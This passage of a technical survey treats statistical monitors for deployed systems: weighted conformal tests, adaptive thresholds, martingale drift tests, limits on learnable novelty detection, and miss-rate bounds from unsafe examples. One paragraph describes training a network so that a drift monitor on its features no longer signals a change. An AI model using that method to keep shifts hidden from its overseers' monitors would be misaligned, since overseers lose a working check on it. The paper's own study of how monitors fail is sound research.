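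where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the calibration inputs and the indicator equals 1 if the calibration score is at least as high as the new one. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With the correct weights, an ordinary input in use again raises an alarm with probability at most α.

In the dirty-lens example, the weights lower the threshold from 2.33 to about 1.83, which returns the monitor to a 1% false alarm rate and a 75% detection rate. This works only if the developer knows the density ratio w and P covers everything that Q can produce. For example, reweighting daylight photographs can't show what an ordinary night looks like.

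For a novelty monitor, the weights must describe the new *ordinary* traffic. Developers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones, but the recent ones may contain novelties. If the classifier learns to recognise a novelty as typical of recent traffic, the novelty gets a large weight. As w(x) grows, the p-value above approaches 1, so the monitor raises no alarm. To estimate the weights properly, the developer would first have to remove the novelties that the monitor is supposed to find.

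Even correct weights can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm. The p-value of x can't fall below w(x) divided by the total weight, however strange x is. Suppose there are 999 calibration inputs and only the scores have drifted, upward by 0.5. The weight then depends only on the score, and it increases with the score because high scores have become relatively more common. An input with a score of 4 has a weight of about 6.5 and typically gets a p-value of about 0.65%, which raises an alarm. An input with a score of 5 has a weight of about 10.7, so its p-value is at least 1.06%, which doesn't raise one. With an upward drift of 1, no score can raise an alarm for about nine calibration sets out of ten.

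The weights also reduce the amount of useful data. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, use the effective sample size, a standard measure from survey statistics:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For two bell curves of equal width whose means are δ standard deviations apart, the effective sample size is approximately n times e to the power −δ². With 999 calibration inputs, a drift of 0.5 standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to about 780, and a drift of 2 reduces it to about 18.

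Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss of detection on nine public data sets. They split each set at random 20 times, set a target false discovery rate of 10%, and estimated the weights with a random forest. They tried both the formula above and a randomised version, which multiplies the new input's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1 so that p-values can get arbitrarily close to zero.

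| Data set | Inputs for training and calibration | Detection rate, unweighted | Weighted | Unweighted, randomised | Weighted, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 178 | 28% | 0% | 44% | 9% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Cardio (fetal heart traces) | 827 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Musk (molecules) | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the tumour data, weighting removed all detections in the standard version and four-fifths of them in the randomised one. The 44% somewhat overstates how well that method performed, because its false discovery rate was 17%, above the target. The figures are also noisy, since each tumour test set had only about five anomalies.

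Because the splits were random, the inliers in the calibration and test sets came from the same source, and the correct weight was 1 for every input. The losses therefore came from weighting when there was no drift to correct, and they do not measure how well weighting performs under drift. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose replacing the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the weighted scores. With this method, the detection rate on the tumour data was 35%, compared with 39% without weights. However, the method gives up the guarantee, because the smoothed p-values approach validity only as the amount of data grows.

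Lee and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation where a known formula made some ordinary points more common in the test batch than in the reference data. They had only 150 reference points, each with 30 coordinates. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, a weighted method that used all the reference points for both training and calibration detected substantially more outliers than methods that split them. These conditions favored weighting because the researchers knew the density ratio exactly and their formula kept it below about 2, so no single input could dominate. A developer whose users have changed in some unknown way has neither advantage and, as Hullman pointed out, still has to choose which shifts to cover.

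### Thresholds that adapt

A developer who can't describe the drift can let the threshold react to mistakes instead. Gibbs and Candès proposed a rule of this kind in 2021 for prediction sets. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict whether a small racing car will crash. Applied to false alarms, the rule replaces the fixed α with a level that changes after every ordinary input:

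$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if ordinary input number t raised a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. Each false alarm makes the monitor more reluctant, and each quiet input makes it slightly more sensitive. After T inputs, the share of false alarms is guaranteed to differ from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

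The proof requires no assumption about the inputs, which can drift, depend on each other or even come from an adversary. With a target of 1%, a starting level of 1% and γ = 0.005, the share of false alarms over 100,000 ordinary inputs is within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Over the first 1,000 inputs, the bound is 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

The guarantee covers only this long-run average, so a monitor that flagged every hundredth ordinary input, regardless of its content, would also satisfy it. With the settings above, the rule also pushes the tolerated level below zero after three false alarms in a row, and the monitor then can't raise any alarm for roughly the next hundred ordinary inputs. If a change in the weather causes the false alarms, the monitor can't raise alarms just as the weather is changing.

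The rule also requires knowing which alarms were false. In Lin and colleagues' application, the car's actual path shows moments later whether the prediction was right. With a novelty monitor, a reviewer has to check the alarms. If the developer skips the review and counts every alarm as a mistake, the rule holds the total alarm rate, including alarms on novelties, at 1%. If a tenth of all traffic then became novel, the monitor would flag at most a tenth of the novelties in the long run.

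*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* describes a method for sensor signals that learns calibration weights from the forecasting model's past predictions. The method is designed to keep the false alarm rate stable as conditions shift.

### Betting against exchangeability

A developer can test for drift instead of correcting for it. A conformal test martingale does this with a running value that is updated after each p-value. Statisticians describe this value as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the stream is not exchangeable. In the version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, each new p-value multiplies the wealth by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it.

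If the stream is exchangeable and the p-values are computed in the classical way, with random tie-breaking and a comparison set that grows as new inputs arrive, the bets are fair. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches λ to 1/λ. A test that signals drift when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false signal over the system's whole life. This is far stricter than a 1% false alarm rate on each input, which allows a thousand false alarms a day. The bound doesn't automatically hold for a single fixed calibration set, and Hennhöfer and colleagues present their own demonstration with such a set as illustrative.

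The inequality limits false signals but not missed drift, so the test is one-sided in the same way as the novelty monitor. With ε = 1/2, the gambler bets only on small p-values. When the dirty lens lowers the scores, p-values get larger and the gambler loses money about twice as fast as on unchanged traffic. The test will almost never detect the drift that makes the monitor look healthier unless the developer also bets on large p-values.

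Drift that starts late can take a long time to detect. On exchangeable traffic, the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per input. If scores drift upwards by 0.5 on the first day, the wealth reaches 100 after about 65 inputs at its average growth rate. If the same drift starts after 1,000 ordinary inputs, the wealth is by then close to zero and takes about 2,750 more inputs to reach 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software therefore offers a variant that keeps starting new bets, which makes it more sensitive to late changes.

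Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *WATCH* that existing tests of this family can raise alarms about only a limited range of hypotheses. *WATCH* combines martingales with weighting and is meant to monitor AI systems after deployment.

Han and Qu (2026) ran such a test on real data in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, a preprint from August. They added a filter to three pretrained forecasting models to keep correcting their forecasts as new data arrived. A martingale test monitored the filter's errors, and when it signalled drift, the filter switched to a mode meant to help it adapt faster. They ran three versions of the set-up on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic, for a total of 135 runs on uncorrupted data.

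The test signalled drift at least once in all 135 runs, and more than a thousand times in some. If the scores had been exchangeable and the textbook guarantee had held, no more than about seven runs should have had any signal. When Han and Qu fed the code artificial exchangeable scores, it signalled in at most one run out of 60, so the code itself was not prone to false alarms.

Some of the signals on real data were correct, because the streams are "clean" only in the sense that nobody tampered with them. Weather and traffic do change, and a test of exchangeability should react to that. Han and Qu also ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, where signals are harder to explain, and it signalled in all 60 runs.

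Responding to the signals made the forecasts worse. During a disturbance in the weather data, the test signalled every five to ten steps, which kept the filter in its emergency mode. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was about twelve times as large as without the test. With the other two, the corrected forecasts diverged in all six runs. The divergence depended on the filter receiving the next 96 values immediately, which is impossible in a deployed system. When those values arrived with a realistic delay, no run diverged, but the final errors were still higher than without the test.

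In an October follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the causes. In the artificial data, the filter was still estimating how noisy its inputs were, and its scores rose gradually as the estimate settled. The eleven versions that learned the noise level during the run each signalled in all 60 runs, while the eight that kept it fixed each signalled in one to three. On the real streams, the test still signalled in every run even with the noise level fixed.

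Overlap between successive forecasts was another cause. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts are scored against 95 of the same values, and one surprising value affects 96 scores in a row. To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated a filter that was given the truth. The textbook version of the test signalled in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast was scored against fresh values, and in 58 or 59 when the forecasts shared values.

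Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. This restored the guarantee in the simulation where the filter was given the ground truth. On the real streams, it reduced the proportion of tests that signalled from about 65% to about 4%, though other forms of dependence may remain and no theorem covers that result. Using so few scores also means that a test takes much longer to gather evidence of a real change.

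The opposite failure also occurred in the follow-up. After a lasting change, the filter adapted within 96 steps and the corrected errors returned to normal, while the uncorrected model's errors stayed high. A test on the corrected errors can therefore detect the change only for a short time. After that, the lack of an alarm shows only that the filter has adjusted. Han and colleagues recommend comparing the adapting system with a frozen copy.

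A system can learn features that prevent such a test from detecting a change. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trains neural networks to do this so that they work better in new conditions. In one example, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations during which the colour of the table changes twice. A martingale test on the camera images signals soon after the colour changes, and so does a test on the internal features of a normally trained network. Majumdar penalizes the network during training when the test's wealth grows, so it learns features that ignore the colour, and the robot performs better on tables it has never seen. A drift test on those features doesn't signal when the table changes colour. That is harmless if colour doesn't matter to the task, but it isn't evidence that the images are exchangeable with the earlier ones.

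## Assumptions that make a detection guarantee possible

Exchangeability between the calibration data and ordinary traffic caps the false alarm rate but does not guarantee detection. Every detector misses some alternative, so guaranteeing detection requires ruling out some alternatives in advance, which means assuming something about inputs the developer has never seen. Theorists have worked out how strong that assumption must be.

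### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain as an inlier distribution, an alternative distribution, and the share π of inputs that come from the alternative. The developer specifies which domains might be real and a set H of detectors. A learning procedure then receives n ordinary inputs and no novelties, and picks a detector from H.

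Let F(h) be the false alarm rate of a detector h and M(h) its miss rate. If the system doesn't also have to sort ordinary inputs into classes, the detector's overall error rate is

$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,F(h) + \pi\,M(h).$$

Detection is learnable if some procedure gets close to the best detector in H as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every possible domain. If $h_n$ is the detector chosen after n inputs, this means

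$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\pi(h_n)\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_\pi(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

with the same sequence ε(n) for all domains. The developer doesn't know π, so the definition has to hold for every π from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learnable only if every possible domain satisfies

$$\inf_{h \in H} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi) \inf_{h \in H} F(h) + \pi \inf_{h \in H} M(h).$$

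A single detector must come arbitrarily close to the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at the same time. H usually includes a detector that never raises an alarm, with F = 0, and one that always does, with M = 0. The right-hand side is then zero, so some detector in H must make almost no errors of either kind.

No detector can be free of errors if the distributions of familiar and novel inputs overlap, meaning that both densities are above zero on a set of inputs with positive probability. An input in that set could have come from either distribution, so any rule for classifying it will sometimes be wrong.

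Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of novelties follow the same curve centered on 3. If half of all inputs are novelties, a threshold of 1.5 makes the fewest errors, with a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 6.7% each. If only 1% are novelties, the best threshold is 3.03, which flags 0.12% of ordinary inputs and misses 51% of novelties. A developer can't tell from ordinary data which threshold to use. Choosing 1.5 when novelties made up 1% of inputs would give an overall error rate of 6.7% instead of 0.6%.

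The main impossibility theorem follows from this. Let φ reduce each detector's output to "ordinary" or "novel", and let $\mathcal{D}^{\text{all}}$ be the set of all domains. Then

$$|\varphi \circ H| > 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{detection is not learnable over } \mathcal{D}^{\text{all}}.$$

So if the developer does not rule out any domain, and two detectors in H disagree about some input, no procedure meets the definition. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC.

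Detection can still be useful when it is not learnable. In the bell-curve example, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate still catches 75% of the novelties, and a safety case might need only a minimum detection rate of that kind. Learnability requires nearly the best possible error rate at every π. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the developer knows π in advance. They add that it makes little sense to ask a detector to guess the source of an input that both sources can produce.

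Some overlap between novel and ordinary inputs is unavoidable. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about a fatal dose, and a detector that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Ordinary data alone provide no evidence about how much a novelty overlaps with ordinary traffic. A developer who has examples of the novelty can train a classifier to estimate the overlap, but the estimate applies only to that kind of novelty.

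### A gap of known width

Even if the developer can rule out overlap between the supports, so that ordinary traffic cannot produce a novel input, detection may not be learnable. For detectors based on standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this setting, given a large enough network, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Without further assumptions, a detector can safely accept only inputs it has already seen, so the guarantee would need roughly as many examples as there are possible inputs.

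Garov and Chaudhuri show how a procedure fails when inputs are points on a line. Suppose ordinary readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second case, ordinary readings avoid a tiny gap around some value y, and every novelty equals y. A finite sample will almost certainly look the same in both cases, so the procedure accepts y with practically the same probability in both.

Suppose a procedure had an expected error of at most λ in every such world. Accepting y means missing every novelty, which adds π to the error, so the procedure can accept y with probability at most about λ/π. This is true for every y between 0 and 1. In the world without a gap, the procedure must therefore flag at least 1 − λ/π of ordinary readings, on average, so

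$$\lambda \;\ge\; (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\pi}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi).$$

If 10% of inputs are novelties, the worst-case expected error is at least 9%, compared with 10% for a monitor that never raises an alarm. The example also disproved a conjecture from an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and contains a nearly ideal detector for each domain.

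In the worlds with a gap, y is some distance from the nearest ordinary reading, but the developer doesn't know how far. Knowing a minimum distance τ makes a detection guarantee possible. Suppose τ is 0.05, so that every novelty is more than 0.05 away from every possible ordinary reading. The detector accepts a new reading if it lies within 0.05 of some training reading, and flags it otherwise. Because the training readings are all ordinary, this detector catches every novelty, however few training readings there are.

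The number of training readings affects only the false alarms. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 20 cells, each 0.05 wide, one training reading in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. False alarms can therefore come only from cells with no training reading. With n training readings, a cell that holds a share p of ordinary readings adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected false alarm rate, and this is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). With 999 training readings, the expected rate is therefore at most 0.74%, whatever the distribution of ordinary readings between 0 and 1. Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar argument to show that about 12,000 readings keep the rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

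If the developer is wrong about τ, the detector can miss every novelty. Suppose ordinary readings avoid only the values between 0.50 and 0.52, and all novelties equal 0.51. A single training reading of 0.49 would make the detector accept 0.51. A developer who doesn't know τ could shrink the radius as data accumulate, and for any given gap the radius would eventually be smaller than the gap. But the developer could never tell from the data when that had happened, and so could not certify the detector at any point.

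In Fang and colleagues' definition, the same ε(n) applies to every domain, so a developer can calculate how many examples are needed before collecting any. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also define a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the procedure eventually stops and delivers a detector with the promised error and confidence. The number of examples it needs depends on the unknown inlier distribution and cannot be bounded in advance. The lack of a bound affects the developer's budget more than the strength of the final claim.

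Knowing τ is enough for non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability also requires the developer to know a limit on how widely ordinary inputs are spread. Without one, ordinary inputs might form a million separate clusters along the line, and a sample of a thousand would miss almost all of them.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. For inputs with d coordinates and a spread of at most R, Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses up to $(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ cells, which is about 10²¹ when d = 10, R = 1 and τ = 0.05. Far fewer examples are enough if the data occupy only a few of these cells. Real data may do so, but the developer would have to show this too.

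Engineering knowledge can sometimes support a value for τ. Many industrial sensors signal their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a cut wire, which gives 0, is at least 4 milliamps away from any valid reading. This gap is deliberate, but it doesn't help detect a sensor stuck at 12 milliamps, which is a valid reading. A single example of a novelty closer than τ to an ordinary input disproves the claimed value, but examples can't prove it. Ordinary data can neither prove nor disprove it, because any sample of ordinary data is compatible with a novelty right next to an ordinary input.

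### Smooth densities and convex supports

A detection guarantee can assume smoothness instead of a known gap between novelties and ordinary inputs. If the supports are disjoint, the density of novelties is zero wherever ordinary inputs occur, and a limit on how fast it changes keeps it low nearby. Suppose the density of novelties on the line changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and ordinary readings again lie between 0 and 1. A detector that accepts everything within 0.001 of a training reading then misses at most about 1% of novelties, and with 37,000 training readings, its expected false alarm rate is below 1%.

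Smoothness rules out novelties concentrated on a few values. With a limit of 10 per unit, novelties must be spread over at least 0.63 of a unit. Gradual wear in a machine might produce such a spread, and knowledge of how parts wear could support the assumption. The assumption fails if an attacker keeps resending the one request that got through. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version in which the density of ordinary inputs is smooth, and the detector accepts only regions where that density is high enough.

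Another assumption is that the inlier support is convex, so any point on a straight line between two possible ordinary inputs is also a possible ordinary input. When each input is a single numerical reading, the detector accepts everything between the lowest and highest training readings. It misses no novelties, because none can lie between two ordinary readings. By the ranking argument behind the conformal test, a new ordinary reading falls outside the range of n training readings with probability at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% when n is 999.

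This method can fail in two dimensions. If nearly all ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the smallest convex shape around a finite sample touches the edge only at the sample points, so the detector flags almost every new ordinary input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other procedure can guarantee detection for all such cases. If ordinary inputs have a density, and so can't concentrate on the boundary, the method works, but the developer can't calculate a sufficient sample size in advance.

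| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Is there a procedure with a guarantee? | Can the developer fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap wider than a known τ | Yes | Only with a known limit on the spread of ordinary inputs |
| Density of novelties, or of ordinary inputs, smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only with a known limit on the spread of ordinary inputs |
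| Convex inlier support in one dimension | Yes | Yes |
| Convex inlier support in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex inlier support in two or more dimensions, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Convexity concerns only ordinary inputs, so ordinary data can count against it. If a machine draws 0 watts when off and 100 watts when running, there is a wide gap between the two readings. A detector based on convexity would accept a reading of 50 watts even if a fault caused it. For photographs, the assumption is false at the level of pixels, because the average of two ordinary photographs looks like a double exposure. Ordinary data can't confirm convexity, since a finite sample can't rule out a small hole in the support. The guarantee also requires disjoint supports, which ordinary data can't establish.

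### Gaps can disappear inside the detector

Many detectors compare a neural network's internal features instead of raw inputs, so the gap has to exist between the features. A network can remove a gap that exists in its inputs. For example, the network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. No network can create a gap between two sources that produce identical inputs, because identical inputs have identical features.

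A value for τ also applies to only one version of the network. Doubling every feature doubles the distances, and retraining can move two inputs closer together or further apart. Evidence for a gap therefore has to come from the exact version the monitor uses, and the developer must check for the gap again after each update.

### A statistical model of the novelties

A developer can also assume a specific shape for the distribution of novelties. Morteza and Li (2021) assumed that the features of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, and that novelties follow another Gaussian with that covariance but a different centre. Gaussians overlap everywhere, so detection isn't learnable in Fang and colleagues' sense, but the model shows how detection depends on the distance between the novelties' centre and those of the known classes.

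Their detector gives each input x the score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i(x)^2\right),$$

where $d_i(x)$ is the distance from x to the centre of class i, measured in standard deviations with an allowance for correlations. Unlike the anomaly scores described so far, a high value here means that an input looks ordinary. If $a_i$ is half the distance between the centre of class i and the centre of the novelties, the average score of a novelty is at most

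$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ P(\text{a novelty lies at least } a_i \text{ from its own centre}) + e^{-a_i^2/2} \Big].$$

This bound falls to zero as the novelties move away from all the known classes. It limits the average score, not the miss rate, although a low average restricts how many novelties can have high scores.

The guarantee weakens in high dimensions. With 512 features, a typical input lies about 22.6 standard deviations from its own centre, so the bound is informative only if the centres are more than about 45 standard deviations apart. The detector also gets worse, because random variation in the extra dimensions hides a shift of constant size. With one known class and centres 10 standard deviations apart, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate catches over 99% of novelties in 100 dimensions, about 72% in 512 and about 44% in 1,000. Morteza and Li's simulations showed the same trend,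 and misses also increased with the number of known classes.

A developer can use ordinary data to test whether the known classes follow bell curves, but not to determine the shape or distance of the novelties. For some faults, engineering knowledge could fill this gap. If a known defect adds a constant to every reading, it shifts the centre of the distribution and leaves the shape unchanged. If the developer can also show that the defect raises the anomaly score by at least three standard deviations, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate will catch at least 75% of the affected readings. Nobody has comparable knowledge about every new kind of request that a chatbot might receive.

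### Learning that knows what it knows

Garov and Chaudhuri base several of their detectors on the principle that an input should be accepted only if no domain compatible with the training data would make it a novelty. KWIK learning, which Taylor and colleagues contrasted with conformal prediction, applies similar reasoning to a list of hypotheses about the right answer.

Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the list contains 100 rules of the form "every input of c or more is dangerous", one for each c from 1 to 100. The system answers when all the remaining rules agree and asks a human when they don't. If one of the rules is correct and the human always answers correctly, the system never gives a wrong answer. Each human answer eliminates at least one rule, so the system asks at most 99 questions in total.

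KWIK needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. They can drift, depend on each other or come from an attacker, but the learner has to ask more questions. If the inputs arrive as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is harmless, every answer eliminates only one rule. An active learner, which chooses the examples that the human labels, could halve the list each time and finish in seven questions. In the tank parable, such a learner could ask about an American tank photographed on a sunny day, and the answer would eliminate the hypothesis that brightness identifies the tank.

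The guarantee fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. Suppose inputs below 10 are dangerous too. After a human labels 50 as harmless, only the rules with c above 50 remain, and all of them classify 5 as harmless. The system accepts 5 without asking the human, and nobody notices the mistake. If the human's answers eventually eliminate every rule, the developer learns that the list was wrong, but the system may accept a dangerous input before then.

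A longer list is more likely to contain the correct rule, but it makes the system ask more questions. If the list contains every possible rule, the surviving rules disagree about every input that a human hasn't yet labelled, so the system has to ask about all of them. Ordinary data can't justify a shorter list, because harmless examples don't show where danger begins. Physics might justify one, for example if engineers know that a part fails only above a certain temperature.

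### Whether safety in an open world can be proved

Thomas Dietterich, one of the researchers behind the 2017 slides on unknown classes, discussed these limits online in response to an essay arguing that engineers could design self-driving cars that provably do not cause accidents. He replied that traditional safety engineering relies on the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and is hard to extend to perception, where a car must recognise when it is seeing something unfamiliar. He thought that existing methods could detect novelty if the representation separated the unfamiliar from the familiar, but he believed that nobody could guarantee such a representation. In his view, developers could at most make the representation capture all known variation in the environment, and he considered large pretrained vision models a practical way to do so.

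Dietterich also pointed out that a self-driving car has to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. He concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved, because the proof would require a perfect measure of the system's ignorance. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he added that an organisation has to maintain safety after deployment by investigating anomalies and near misses, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat.

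The essay accepts the general conclusion but denies that it applies to the narrower goal of cars that do not cause accidents. It compares this goal to software security. A programmer can prove that code is free of certain known kinds of flaw, and the proof is valuable even though a criminal might still trick an employee into revealing a password. The essay argues that demanding a solution to the harder problem first would delay progress on one that engineers can solve.

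Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers would state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they can shrink them. The author agreed and renamed his essay accordingly.

The comparison with software only partly carries over to novelty detection. Programmers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows because they can define a buffer overflow exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of all dangerous novelties. The theorem about a known gap is still the kind of proof the two men agreed on. It guarantees that a monitor misses no dangerous novelties, assuming they are all more than τ away from ordinary inputs in the monitor's representation.

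If a developer weakens that assumption by reducing τ from 0.05 to 0.01, the guarantee covers novelties much closer to ordinary inputs, but the number of cells in the proof increases fivefold in one dimension and almost ten-million-fold in ten dimensions.

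## Measuring the miss rate on known dangers

Detection guarantees that rely on a known gap or a smooth density need an assumption about unseen inputs. A developer who has examples of dangerous inputs can instead measure how many of them a monitor catches, and can set the threshold so that the miss rate on such inputs has a proven upper limit. The proof applies the same ranking argument to unsafe examples instead of ordinary ones.

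### Calibrating on unsafe examples

Suppose a developer scores 19 dangerous inputs and sets the monitor to raise an alarm whenever a new input scores at least as high as the lowest of them. If a new dangerous input is exchangeable with the 19 and no scores tie, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it comes last, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. With $N$ examples and the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, the same reasoning gives

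$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{N+1}.$$

This argument doesn't use ordinary inputs, so it doesn't limit false alarms. But the developer chooses what counts as dangerous. The examples can be inputs that led to crashes, whether or not they looked unusual, so the bound applies to harm and not just to novelty.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built warning systems for cars and robots this way in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their method starts with a program that forecasts the next few seconds, assuming nobody intervenes. In the driving case, the program predicts how close another vehicle will come. The situation counts as unsafe if the vehicle actually comes too close, which is known only afterwards.

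The developer collects past situations, keeps those that turned out to be unsafe, and records the distance that the program had predicted for each. When a new situation arises, the system compares its predicted distance with those on the list. It warns the driver unless the new situation looks safer than roughly a share 1 − ε of the unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the average miss rate is at most

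$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N+1},$$

where the second term allows for rounding. With 49 unsafe examples that term is 2%, so a developer who wants a miss rate of at most 5% sets ε to 3%.

With too few unsafe examples, the system gives too many false alarms to be useful. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ranking and keeps its miss rate at or below ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of unsafe examples. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the system must give a warning in at least half of all safe situations. They recommend about 30 examples for a 5% limit.

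The tests of the driver warning used two public collections of recorded drives, one from Boston and Singapore and one from the company Lyft. Vehicles in the same scene affect one another, so the tests used one random trajectory from each scene. Each calibration set contained only about 50 to 70 unsafe situations. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and on the Boston and Singapore data the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

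In another test, the system had to warn when a robot gripper would fail to grasp a simulated object. The score was a neural network's estimate of the probability of success. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%.

When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90–95% of the successful grasps. A random score makes both this monitor and the ordinary conformal test useless, but this monitor flags nearly everything, while the ordinary test flags almost nothing.

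The bound on misses does not depend on how common unsafe situations are, because the method uses only the unsafe examples. A developer can therefore deliberately collect far more of them than ordinary traffic would provide, as long as they resemble those that will occur. Recalibrating after deployment is harder because a warning can make the driver brake and prevent a collision, so the log records a safe outcome for a situation that would have been unsafe.

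### An average bound and a high-confidence bound

Like the cap on false alarms, the 5% limit from 19 examples applies to the average over possible calibration sets. For the developer's own set, the true miss rate exceeds 10% if none of the 19 examples came from the lowest-scoring 10% of dangers, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

Luo and colleagues argue that the average is often enough, because most drivers will meet at most one imminent collision in their lives, and the average is the relevant probability for them. They concede that it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures can be correlated. For example, an unlucky calibration set could correlate them, since every car in the fleet would have the same threshold.

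As evidence that large variations are rare, they report how much the miss rate varied between random splits of the Lyft data. With a target of 4%, the variance was 0.0019, which they consider very low. But that variance is equivalent to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Small test sets account for part of the spread, so the true miss rates varied less than this, but the result does not show that one calibration set is as good as another.

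A developer who wants confidence in one particular monitor can calculate how many examples are necessary. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is $M$ and the developer tests it on $n$ independent dangerous inputs. The probability that it catches all of them is $(1-M)^n$. If the true rate were above ε, this probability would be less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The developer chooses $n$ so that such a lucky result would have a probability of at most δ:

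$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the developer needs about 3/ε examples. The same number is enough if the developer sets the threshold at the examples' lowest score. The true miss rate then exceeds ε only if none of the examples came from the lowest-scoring fraction ε of dangers, which again has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

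| Limit on the miss rate | Examples for an average bound | Examples for 95% confidence, no misses | Examples for 95% confidence, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last column applies to a test of a monitor whose threshold is already fixed. One miss raises the requirement by more than half.

A high-confidence bound on the miss rate requires fewer examples than Luo and colleagues suggest. They say the number of examples grows with 1/ε² for a high-confidence bound but only with 1/ε for a bound that holds on average, where ε is the miss rate to be shown. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound. If the monitor misses none of the examples, this inequality requires about 600 of them to show a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The exact calculation requires 59, about three times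 as many as the average bound.

These figures assume independent examples, so similar video frames of one accident count as a single example. Catching ten out of ten accidents supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 26%.

### Failures flagged by a human

Some dangers have no formula, such as a drone flying too close to a table for the comfort of people in the room. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) let a person define the danger by watching a robot and stopping any run that becomes unsafe. When the person stops a run, the system saves the robot's state, including its position, orientation and velocity. It then raises an alarm whenever the robot's state comes within some distance $r$ of a saved one.

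To choose $r$, the method measures the distance from each saved state to the nearest other saved state. With 25 saved states and a miss rate limit of 20%, $r$ is the 21st smallest of these 25 distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that the average miss rate is then at most 20%, even though the method sets no failures aside for calibration.

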